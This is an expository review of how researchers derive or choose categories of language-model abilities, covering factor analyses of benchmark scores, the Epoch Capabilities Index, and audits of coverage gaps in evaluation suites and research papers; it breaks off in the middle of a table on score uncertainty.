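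The next step is to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would reproduce these correlations. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, which says how strongly its scores depend on that factor. If the factors are uncorrelated with each other, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is

*r* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …

where *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two benchmarks' loadings on the first factor, and so on.

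With one factor, the best fit gives every benchmark a loading of 0.89 and predicts a correlation of 0.79 for every pair. That is roughly right, but it misses that trivia correlates more strongly with law than with algebra or logic. A better fit has a general factor with loadings of 0.85 for all four benchmarks, plus a factor for trivia and law and another for algebra and logic, each with loadings of 0.48. Trivia and algebra share only the general factor, so their predicted correlation is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. Trivia and law also share a second factor, so their predicted correlation is 0.72 + 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.95.

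Someone then has to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps those that explain more variance than a single benchmark contributes. Parallel analysis keeps those that explain more variance than factors from random data of the same size would. Someone also has to name the factors, since the calculation doesn't label what trivia and law have in common as "knowledge".

Principal component analysis is a similar method. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In the example, the first component is a plain average and captures 84% of the variance. The second contrasts trivia and law with algebra and logic and captures 13%. Kaiser's rule would keep only the first. The single factor explained a little less, 79%, because factor analysis sets aside variance peculiar to one benchmark, such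 as the effect of an awkward answer format. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that principal component analysis counts that variance as ability too.

### One factor, three factors or eight

The early studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they covered GPT-3 and its contemporaries or small open models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, who later led the work on DeepMind's list of faculties, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which a single score would have hidden. However, 29 models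 is a small sample, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found only one factor in a much larger sample, 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. That factor explained 85% of the variance across 22 tests, and a separate analysis of 88 models on ten language tests gave the same figure. The following year, Ilić and Gilles Gignac removed near-duplicate models and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. They found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. General factors in human intelligence typically explain 40% to 50%.

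In 2025, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, applied principal component analysis to newer models' benchmark scores. It found that the first component captured about half the variance and that the second was borderline by parallel analysis. Models that were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics scored high on the second component, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

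Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, went furthest in the other direction. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, some of which cut across the usual labels. GPQA and TriviaQA, both question-answering tests, depended mainly on different factors, while a summarisation test shared a factor with a mathematics test, perhaps because both reward exactness. The "social and ethical judgment" factor is less convincing than some of the others, because its strongest loading is only 0.38, which means it explains at most about 14% of the variance in any one task.

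The 2026 studies mostly found a dominant factor again. Kearns kept five factors for 19 reasoning and language tasks, but the largest accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The most recent analysis, *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot that included tests of professional and agentic work. Of 421 model configurations, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Parallel analysis of these 96 kept one factor, and the first principal component captured 79% of the variance.

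| Study | Models | Tests | Result | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | three factors | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić, 2023 | 1,232 | 22 | one factor | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | a general factor and a narrower one | 66% by the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2025 | 60 | 44 | eight factors | at least 85% together |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | one large component, one borderline | about half by the first |
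| Kearns, 2026 | open models from one leaderboard | 19 | five factors | 72% of shared variance by the largest |
| Zhu, 2026 | 96 | 12 | one factor | 79% by the first component |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of only the variance the tests have in common.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the researchers' statistical choices rather than from the models. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated and rotated them so that each task loaded mainly on a few. Ilić avoided this kind of rotation because it spreads the general factor's variance over the other factors, which mathematically rules out a general factor. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate, and the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.51. One could therefore add a general factor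 above them, as in theories of human intelligence, which would partly resolve the conflict with Ilić.

The factors also depend on the scale of the scores. Kearns converted percentages to a scale on which a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than a gain from 50% to 55%. The dominant factor then split into three, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. He also built a model that accounts for each language model's size, and credits it with removing a factor that was mostly a stand-in for size. But the split had appeared before he added size, so the new scale seems to have caused most of the change. When Zhu applied a similar conversion to the newer data, the largest factor's share instead rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

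The sample of models is a deeper problem. Psychologists can test a sample of people and generalise to a population that changes slowly, but it's less clear what a population of language models would be. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and a leaderboard can include dozens of near-copies of one popular model, each counted as a separate subject. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept fewer than one in six.

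### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has gone ahead and put all models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they first applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *α* for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

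This is the same S-shaped curve that ADeLe uses, with *C* in place of the ability score and *D* in place of the demand level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% and 25%.

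Unlike ADeLe, the index infers difficulty from the models' scores, so nobody has to rate it. It can also compare two models that were never run on the same test, provided enough other models link their tests together. This matters because benchmarks go out of date quickly, and a test that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy to separate those of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Overview* reports that the index combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but other models can still move relative to those two when it adds benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

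They also say that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. It chose those two categories by subject, as an expert would.

### When every model has the ability

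The ADeLe Team makes the main objection to deriving categories from scores. An ability that all the models have, or that they all lack, can't explain differences in their scores, so it won't appear as a factor.

Suppose the new models in the worked example score 20 points higher because the old ones often misread instructions and the new ones don't. A later evaluator drops the old models because nobody uses them any more, and repeats the analysis on the other four.

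| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation, all eight models | Correlation, new models only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and law | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Algebra and logic | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Trivia and algebra | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Law and logic | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Trivia and logic | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| Law and algebra | 0.69 | −0.10 |

The general factor has disappeared. The first principal component now captures 45% of the variance instead of 84%, and the second also captures 45%, so both are kept under Kaiser's rule. The evaluator would report two unrelated abilities, knowledge and reasoning, where the earlier analysis found one, even though the questions and the new models' scores are the same. The new models still need to follow instructions to answer anything, but an evaluator who took the list of abilities from this analysis would have no category for instruction following and might stop testing it.

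At the other extreme, if no model can do a task at all, every score in its column is zero and the column's correlation with other columns is undefined. Ilić had a milder version of this problem. He started with 60 tests but dropped those on which too many models scored close to random guessing, leaving 22. An ability measured only by the other 38 could not become a factor.

Scores also can't produce categories for abilities that nobody tested. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine patients. In one, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has ruled out. Ten models' scores ranged from 0 to 1 on versions that showed the boxes only as an image. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the image. A factor analysis of text benchmarks would not have revealed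 these differences.

To check whether their factors were stable, Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, five times, and got nearly the same eight factors. This shows that the factors didn't depend on a small group of models, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a random cut leaves a similar mixture of weak and strong models. In the example above, removing any two of the eight models would still leave both old and new ones. Testing the objection would require removing a whole generation.

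Zhu came closer by adjusting every score for the model's release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, as one would expect if mixing old and new models had inflated it. But the data are compatible with anything from a 33-point drop to a small rise. Epoch AI warns that differences in release date may also inflate its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

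The general factor has so far persisted across several generations of models, longer than the worked example would suggest, but the finer categories have not. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor, defined by tests of how well a model predicts raw text. None of the later studies in the table reports one, mostly because the later leaderboards don't include such tests.

### What scores can do that experts can't

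The best argument for deriving categories from scores is that scores can show that experts' categories are wrong. Ilić and Gignac tried to confirm four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain knowledge. Their model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they had to abandon it. Knowledge and reading ended up in one factor, and quantitative knowledge had no factor of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless score general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as three separate domains of AGI. Anyone who scores these domains separately should at least show that current models can be good at one and bad at another.

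The failure might also mean that the researchers put tests in the wrong categories. They had filed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, under fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 with a quantitative test in the same category, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had filed under reading. Burnell and colleagues had labelled HellaSwag "domain knowledge", but in their data it grouped with comprehension. The scores therefore gave reason to doubt both expert labels, without anyone having to settle what "reasoning" means.

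One general factor may also be enough for most predictions. Epoch AI's index gives each model a single capability score, which explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The index does not include METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Capability scores still explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

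Expert categories such as mathematics and coding add only a little information about which benchmarks rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests from the same category and 0.68 between tests from different ones.

Further factors can improve predictions slightly even when they don't meet the usual criteria for keeping them. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A benchmark can therefore deserve its own column on a leaderboard even if it doesn't form its own factor.

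None of this shows that there is one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a developer can only improve a single ability that helps with everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The 20-point gain in the worked example could come from better instruction following, or from four separate teams that each improved one subject. Epoch AI takes the unusual profile of Claude models, which are strong at coding but not exceptional at mathematics, as weak evidence for the contingent world.

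In the deep world, a good coding score gives an evaluator reason to expect progress on a neglected ability as well, but in the contingent world it is little evidence about abilities that no company has worked on. Evaluators also can't use the general factor to audit coverage, because it puts nearly every benchmark in the same category.

### What brain researchers got from data

Brain researchers have also derived categories from data, with the advantage that human brains don't change from one year's studies to the next. In *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021), Elizabeth Beam and colleagues used the text and brain coordinates of nearly 20,000 articles to group brain structures by the mental terms that tended to appear in articles reporting activity there. In articles set aside for testing, the links between terms and brain structures held up better for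 the resulting domains than for expert frameworks, including the Research Domain Criteria of the US National Institute of Mental Health.

The categories also had different boundaries. Vision, language and memory were separate domains, whereas the institute's framework groups perception, language and memory under "cognitive systems". These abilities involve largely different parts of the brain, though a psychiatrist may have good reasons to group them.

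Poldrack and colleagues had tried a different method in 2012, using several thousand articles from the Neurosynth database. They fitted a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents and allows each document to mix several topics. One term can belong to several topics, and the topics have no is-a or measured-by relations. A topic can show that researchers often mention two processes together, but not whether one process is a kind of the other or whether researchers merely study both with the same task.

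Both projects could find only what researchers had chosen to study and write about, much as factor analysis can find only abilities on which the tested models differ. The topic model also depended on experts, because Poldrack and colleagues limited its vocabulary to terms from the Cognitive Atlas.

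## Which gaps do shared taxonomies find in AI evaluation suites?

Researchers who have audited AI evaluation with shared taxonomies agree that few tests cover social reasoning, and most also found few tests of metacognition. Other gaps appear in only some audits, often because the other taxonomies have no category for the ability. All the auditors used categories drawn up by experts rather than derived from test scores. Their counts show where tests are scarce, but not whether models are weak in those areas.

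### How a coverage audit works

An auditor chooses a taxonomy, labels each test with the abilities it measures, counts the tests in each category, and compares the counts with a standard for what the suite should cover. Without a standard, the auditor can tell only which categories have fewer tests than others.

In this invented example, a company wants to sell an AI system for customer service and has tested it on ten benchmarks. Seven cover mathematics and coding, two cover answering questions about long documents, and one simulates conversations with customers. The company has decided how many tests it wants in each of four categories.

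| Category | Minimum wanted | Tests, counted by main ability | Tests, counted by every ability they require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Memory | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Social cognition | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The suite has too few tests of memory and social cognition if each test is counted only under its main ability. If each test is counted under every ability it requires, only social cognition has too few. But the second count overstates how well the suite covers memory, because the company can't get a memory score from a long-document benchmark that requires memory along with much else.

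*AgentAtlas* (2026) rates 15 benchmarks for AI agents on a three-point scale. A benchmark gets 0 for a property it doesn't test, 1 if its tasks may require the property but nothing scores it, and 2 if it scores the property directly. Nine of the 15 got a 2 for tool execution, one for memory and state, and none for efficiency. Most got a 1 for "control", which a yes-or-no count would have to record as either covered or missing.

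According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no widely accepted taxonomy of AI capabilities, so policymakers have to assess them from many separate benchmarks and sources. Researchers who audit benchmarks also disagree about what good coverage would look like. In *From Remembering to Metacognition*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks with a perfectly even spread over all categories. On one of their indices, where 1 means perfectly even, mathematics benchmarks scored 0.36 and professional exams 0.62. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) reject evenness as a goal and call for coverage that suits the intended use.

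Fang and colleagues have the better standard. A mathematics benchmark is supposed to test some abilities more than others, and a company has no reason to run as many tests of moral judgment as of coding unless its product needs both equally. An even spread also depends on how finely someone has divided the list of abilities. If an auditor splits "reasoning" into three categories, an even spread gives it three times as many tests as an ability left as one category.

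### What companies test at launch

When a company releases a model, it publishes the model's scores on a suite of benchmarks. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) audited the launch suites for three models from late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They chose launch suites because companies optimise their models against these benchmarks. The three suites contained 37 distinct benchmarks in total.

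The taxonomy adapts a scheme from *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a book-length survey that matches functions of the human brain to the state of AI.

| Tier | State of the function in AI | Functions listed in the audit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | well developed | 6 | visual perception, language comprehension, face recognition |
| L2 | partially developed | 16 | planning, logical reasoning, working memory, attention |
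| L3 | underexplored | 12 | cognitive flexibility, theory of mind, lifelong learning, touch |

GPT-5.2 assigned functions to each benchmark, and the benchmark's highest function set its tier. Mineault and colleagues ran this labelling 50 times to check whether it was stable. Nearly all the benchmarks fell in L2, with two clear exceptions, ARC-AGI-2 and τ²-bench. GPT-5.2 labelled ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, as a test of cognitive flexibility. It labelled τ²-bench, in which a model helps simulated customers, as a test of social reasoning and theory of mind.

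The highest-tier rule strengthens this result in one respect. A benchmark that mostly tests planning but also tests cognitive flexibility would count as L3, so L3 functions are counted even when an L2 function is more prominent. The rule does undercount L1 functions, because any benchmark that also involves planning or reasoning moves to a higher tier. The 50 runs provide weaker support, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run, and Mineault and colleagues don't describe checking the benchmark labels against human ones.

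Such a check might question the label for τ²-bench, for example. The benchmark requires a model to work with a customer, but a model could also fail by misusing a tool or breaking a company rule. On the three-point scale from *AgentAtlas*, theory of mind would arguably get a 1 here, because the tasks require it but the benchmark doesn't score it separately. If so, the launch suites had no direct test of theory of mind.

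The scheme is also somewhat circular. L3 means "underexplored", and *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reuses the tiers, describes them as levels of "research maturity". They don't rank functions by difficulty or importance. It is unsurprising that companies have few tests of functions that AI researchers have rarely explored.

This result was not inevitable, however. L1 functions are well developed, and the late-2025 suites also had almost no benchmarks that stopped at L1, whereas GPT-4's 2023 suite had several. This is probably because companies pick benchmarks on which a new model can show progress. They have little use for one that every model passes or every model fails, so the published tests tend to come from the middle tier, and the functions in that tier change as models improve.

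Some of the 12 functions in L3 aren't gaps for a language model. One is autonomic regulation, which in people controls things like breathing and heart rate. RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025), a reprint of the section that defines the tiers, notes that a chatbot has no blood pressure to regulate. Whether other functions count as gaps depends on which tier they are assigned to. The reprint puts episodic memory (memory of particular experiences) in L3 together with lifelong learning, whereas Mineault and colleagues list it in L2. A benchmark that tested whether a model remembers last week's conversation would therefore be one of the few L3 tests under the original scheme, but one of many L2 tests in the audit.

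The list also doesn't quite match the argument Mineault and colleagues use it to support. They think AI training and testing neglect six areas: metacognition, emotional intelligence, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, reasoning about people and everyday situations, and abductive reasoning. Abductive reasoning, or coming up with a new explanation for an observation, isn't among the 34 functions. GPT-5.2 would probably have classified a test of it as logical reasoning, in L2. The closest function to metacognition is "self-reflection".

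### The same tiers for brain datasets

Mineault and colleagues also sorted brain research into the three tiers. They collected the tasks from 21 datasets of intensive brain recordings, assigned each task to a tier and cross-checked the assignments against the Cognitive Atlas. This makes their paper the most direct link between the Atlas and AI evaluation. They did most of this work by hand, but used Claude Opus 4.5 to tag the tasks in two collections with more than 50 tasks each, one of them Individual Brain Charting.

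Most of the large datasets were about vision and language, which are L1 functions. But when the researchers had a language model label the articles in NeuroQuery and about 12,000 preprints from 2025, they found many studies of L2 functions and fewer of L3 functions, though typically in small, short experiments. Neuroscientists are therefore interested in these functions but haven't recorded them at scale. Mineault and colleagues want large-scale recordings of them as training data for AI, and propose about 500 hours as a first milestone.

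The link between the fields is still loose. The researchers used the Atlas for the brain tasks but labelled the AI benchmarks only with functions from the three-tier scheme. A reader could learn from the paper that both fields have little large-scale data on cognitive flexibility, but couldn't look up which brain-imaging contrast corresponds to ARC-AGI-2.

### What researchers write papers about

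Fang and colleagues audited research papers instead of benchmarks, using a much more detailed taxonomy of 14 domains and 91 subskills. They drew an initial list of abilities from psychology and neuroscience textbooks, and ten research assistants then searched 50 years of literature for definitions and measures of each. The researchers merged overlapping abilities and dropped those with no counterpart in a model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. They kept cultural competence and moral reasoning as separate domains because language models interact with people from many cultures and give advice with moral consequences.

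Fang and colleagues arranged the domains in three layers, according to how early an ability develops in children and which other abilities it builds on. Perception, attention and memory are at the bottom, while planning, metacognition and moral reasoning are at the top. These layers are unrelated to the tiers of Liu and colleagues, although both are labelled L1, L2 and L3. Attention, for example, is in Fang and colleagues' lowest layer but in Liu and colleagues' middle tier.

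Three language models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each read 31,505 papers from four leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. They kept 15,934 in which a language model was central, and labelled each with one or more domains. A label was "strong" if the ability was a direct object of study and "weak" if it was only background. The models were instructed not to match technical terms to mental ones, so a paper about a language model's "attention" mechanism didn't count as a study of attention for that reason alone. A majority vote settled most papers, and Claude Opus 4.8 decided the remaining 27%.

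To check the labels, two cognitive scientists independently labelled 50 of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree 60% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.70 means they actually agreed 88% of the time. This reasonably good agreement between two humans shows that experts can apply the categories fairly consistently, but not that the language models applied them correctly. It is also weak evidence about the rare categories, which matter most in an audit. Only about one in 276 of the screened papers studied theory of mind directly, so a sample of 50 would probably contain none unless someone had selected for that topic.

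| Domain | Papers that study it directly | Most common subskill | Share of those papers | Share for the second subskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language: meaning | 3,551 (22.3%) | meaning of combined words | 91% | 87% |
| Reasoning | 3,388 (21.3%) | deduction | 68% | 63% |
| Planning and decisions | 2,149 (13.5%) | comparing and selecting options | 93% | 78% |
| Perception | 1,954 (12.3%) | recognising features and patterns | 99% | 71% |
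| Memory | 916 (5.7%) | working memory | 69% | 41% |
| Attention | 722 (4.5%) | selective attention | 99% | 22% |
| Language: use in context | 560 (3.5%) | fitting the context | 98% | 67% |
| Metacognition | 482 (3.0%) | monitoring | 98% | 57% |
| Social reasoning | 281 (1.8%) | combining social information | 82% | 77% |
| Emotion | 162 (1.0%) | recognising emotions | 99% | 65% |
| Theory of mind | 114 (0.7%) | taking another's perspective | 82% | 81% |
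| Moral reasoning | 100 (0.6%) | moral judgment | 100% | 20% |
| Cultural competence | 95 (0.6%) | using cultural knowledge | 100% | 63% |
| Creativity | 75 (0.5%) | coming up with ideas | 100% | 79% |

Six domains were under 2%. Fang and colleagues emphasise a second kind of gap, within domains. In ten of the 14 domains, the most common subskill appeared in at least 90% of the domain's papers; the median was 97.9%. They think this suggests a domain can look well covered even when researchers mainly study one part of it.

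The last column of the table suggests that this concentration is less general. A paper can cover several subskills, so one subskill can appear in nearly every paper without crowding out the others. In 11 of the 14 domains, the second most common subskill also appeared in more than half of the papers. Concentration is clear in attention and moral reasoning, where the second most common subskill appeared in only about a fifth. Almost all researchers who study attention in language models test whether the models can ignore distractions, and few test whether they can stay focused for a long time. Concentration is milder in metacognition, where nearly all the papers cover monitoring, 57% cover control of one's own thinking, and 17% cover knowledge of one's own abilities.

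Which domains fall below the 2% line also depends on how Fang and colleagues divided the list. Of the 114 papers on theory of mind, 62 also counted among the 281 on social reasoning. Merging the two domains, as DeepMind does under "social cognition", gives 281 + 114 − 62 = 333 papers, or 2.1%, and reduces the number of neglected domains from six to four. Papers on the merged domain are still rare, so it is safer to report the count than whether the domain falls above or below 2%.

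### Sorting questions by Bloom's taxonomy

Other auditors have borrowed a taxonomy from education. Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published it in 1956 to classify what teachers want students to be able to do. Its revised form has six levels (remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating) and four types of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive).

*LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy* (Thomas Huber and Christina Niklaus, 2025) mapped prominent language-model benchmarks onto the taxonomy's six levels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper found an emphasis on the lower levels and marked deficits in analysing, evaluating and creating.

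Zhang and colleagues then used a language model to label the questions in 23 benchmarks. Naming the vitamin a chemical reaction needs counts as remembering, finding a patient's body mass index counts as applying, and finding how many solutions an equation has in a given interval counts as analysing. They also found mostly low-level questions, but exam-style benchmarks such as AGIEval and Humanity's Last Exam had substantial shares of analysing and evaluating questions. Almost all the benchmarks had few questions on creating or metacognitive knowledge.

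Zhang and colleagues report agreement of at least 90% between their labels and those of three human experts and two other language models, on a sample of 800 questions. But they counted two labels as agreeing if the labels were no more than one level apart. Two people picking among six levels at random would agree 44% of the time by that rule. A program that labelled every question "understanding" would agree with the experts on every question they called remembering, understanding or applying, which is most of the questions.

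A more basic difficulty is that the labeller can misclassify questions, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A multiple-choice question describes a teacher who develops a new class curriculum and asks what role this illustrates. The labeller filed it under "creating" because the teacher creates something, but the model answering the question only has to pick an option. If the labeller often made this mistake, the true share of "creating" questions is even smaller than the small share reported.

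A question at a low level in Bloom's taxonomy also isn't necessarily easy. Recalling an obscure fact belongs to the lowest level, remembering, but nearly everyone can fail to do it. Bloom's levels describe the kind of response a question calls for. Unlike ADeLe's demand levels, they aren't meant to predict whether a model will answer correctly.

### Gaps that survive a change of taxonomy

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind see gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They give no counts, so this is an expert judgement, unlike the audits above. They think useful benchmarks already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge.

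| Ability | Launch suites (Mineault) | Research papers (Fang) | Bloom's taxonomy | DeepMind's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning, theory of mind | one clear test | 1.8% and 0.7% | no category | gap |
| Metacognition | "self-reflection", in the thinly tested tier | 3.0%, mostly monitoring | scarce, as a type of knowledge | gap |
| Learning over time | in the thinly tested tier | no domain | no category | gap |
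| Attention | in the well-tested tier | 4.5%, mostly selective attention | no category | gap |
| Emotion | in the thinly tested tier | 1.0% | no category | no separate faculty |
| Creativity | no category | 0.5% | "creating" is scarce | no separate faculty |
| Moral reasoning, cultural competence | no category | 0.6% each | no category | no separate faculty |

The gap in social reasoning is the most robust, since it appears under every taxonomy that includes social reasoning. The gap in metacognition is nearly as robust, although about four times as many papers study metacognition directly as study theory of mind.

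An auditor cannot report a shortage of tests for an ability that the taxonomy omits. Burnell and colleagues, for example, left creativity off their list of ten faculties because people disagree about how to define it and about what makes a creative product good. They do cover parts of it elsewhere, such as the ability to generate varied ideas. Three of the four columns also omit moral reasoning.

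The audits are also less independent than their agreement suggests. Sihang Jiang and Yanghua Xiao worked on both the Fang and the Zhang papers. All four taxonomies come from the study of humans, so none would reveal a missing test for an ability that only AI systems have. Language models did most of the labelling in three of the columns.

### When a shortage of tests matters

A shortage of tests for an ability matters if a weakness in that ability would cause problems when the system is used and the existing tests wouldn't reveal it. A low test count doesn't establish either condition.

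The number of papers on an ability may not reflect how well benchmarks cover it. Fang and colleagues included papers that explain or improve an ability as well as those that test it, so a hundred papers on reasoning might all use the same benchmark, while a single paper on theory of mind might introduce a good one. They also searched only four AI conferences, and tests of social or moral reasoning may appear elsewhere. The two kinds of count are similar for reasoning, which made up 21.3% of the papers and 18.5% of what the 445 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues set out to measure.

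A suite can also cover less than its number of benchmarks suggests, because some benchmarks largely repeat each other. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 51 models' scores on 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world. All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.49, and general skill with images and language accounted for about half of what the benchmarks shared. Four of the 12 retained 78.5% of the suite's power to tell models apart.

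Labels can also make coverage look worse than it is. In Fang and colleagues' data, language use in context was a direct target of 560 papers and part of the background in another 2,192. Some benchmarks combine abilities on purpose. The 820 problems in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) are hard because each requires several mental operations at once. An auditor who gave this benchmark one label would miss most of what it demands. A model that did well on it would probably have no severe weakness in any of those operations, but one that did badly could be weak in any of them.

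Models also aren't necessarily weak at untested abilities. Zhang and colleagues built a test set covering all of Bloom's levels and used it to test Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The model scored 0.77 on creating, the level that existing benchmarks cover least, and 0.68 on evaluating, which they cover better. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted neuropsychological tests and found that leading models did well when the material was plain text, but struggled when it came as images or became more complex. The important gap there was in the tests' format and difficulty, which counting the tests for each ability wouldn't reveal.

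An ability that is missing from launch suites may have tests elsewhere. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) devotes a section to existing methods and benchmarks for metacognition, and entrants in DeepMind's competition have since built more. For such abilities, companies may only need to adopt existing tests. The launch audit also covers suites only as of late 2025. Mineault and colleagues mention a later model, Anthropic's Mythos, but didn't audit its suite. Finding out what companies leave untested now would require repeating their count with the newest launch documents.

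Mineault and colleagues offer some evidence that the neglected abilities matter, based on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a system had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means the risk falls more as the work goes on.

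If a model and a group of people each complete half of all 90-minute tasks, the researchers' fitted curves put the people at about 20% of 16-hour tasks and the model at about 3%. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better on long tasks partly because they notice their mistakes and change course, which is metacognition.

Differences in skill among the people combined in the human curve could also explain why their risk of failure falls over time. Those who get through the first few hours of a task are mostly the more skilled people, so the group's risk would fall even if nobody ever recovered from a mistake. On the same curves, the model does better than people on short tasks. Its success rate would fall to 80% at about 17 minutes, while people's would fall to 80% at about 4 minutes.

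Their other evidence comes from asking three leading models to write a web application with three chess positions in which the player can win in one move. The models wrote competent code but often included impossible positions. In longer sessions, Claude Code kept making such errors despite feedback, and never checked its work with a chess library it had already imported. Mineault and colleagues interpret this as poor metacognition and inflexibility, but the model might just be bad at composing chess positions. Telling it to check every position with the library could separate these explanations. If it then succeeded, it had the necessary skills but had failed to recognise when to use them.

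## What should be done with categories that have few tests?

Evaluators should keep categories with few tests in the taxonomy, but they shouldn't publish a separate score for a category until it has enough tests. They still need to write more tests, but in the meantime they can report a score for the broader category or use results from related categories to estimate the small category's score more accurately.

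### Why broad taxonomies have a long tail

Researchers return to popular topics, so a few categories collect most of the tests, leaving few for each of the others. *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* reports that some terms in its vocabulary occur in over 12,000 of about 13,500 brain research articles, but half occur in fewer than 76. This is one reason Menuet and colleagues could test only 51 of more than 800 concepts.

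A more detailed list has more categories with few tests, because dividing a category spreads the same tests more thinly. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o name the skills needed for 46,000 benchmark items. It produced 128,000 different names, but only 278 applied to at least 100 items.

Merging rare categories loses detail, while keeping them separate leaves too little data for each. Evaluators only have to make this choice when they report results, provided they store the narrow label with each item. Anyone can then combine the results later, which wouldn't be reversible if the evaluator had kept only the broad score.

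### How uncertain is a score from 12 items?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has tested a model on 280 items about social cognition:

| Subcategory | Right answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
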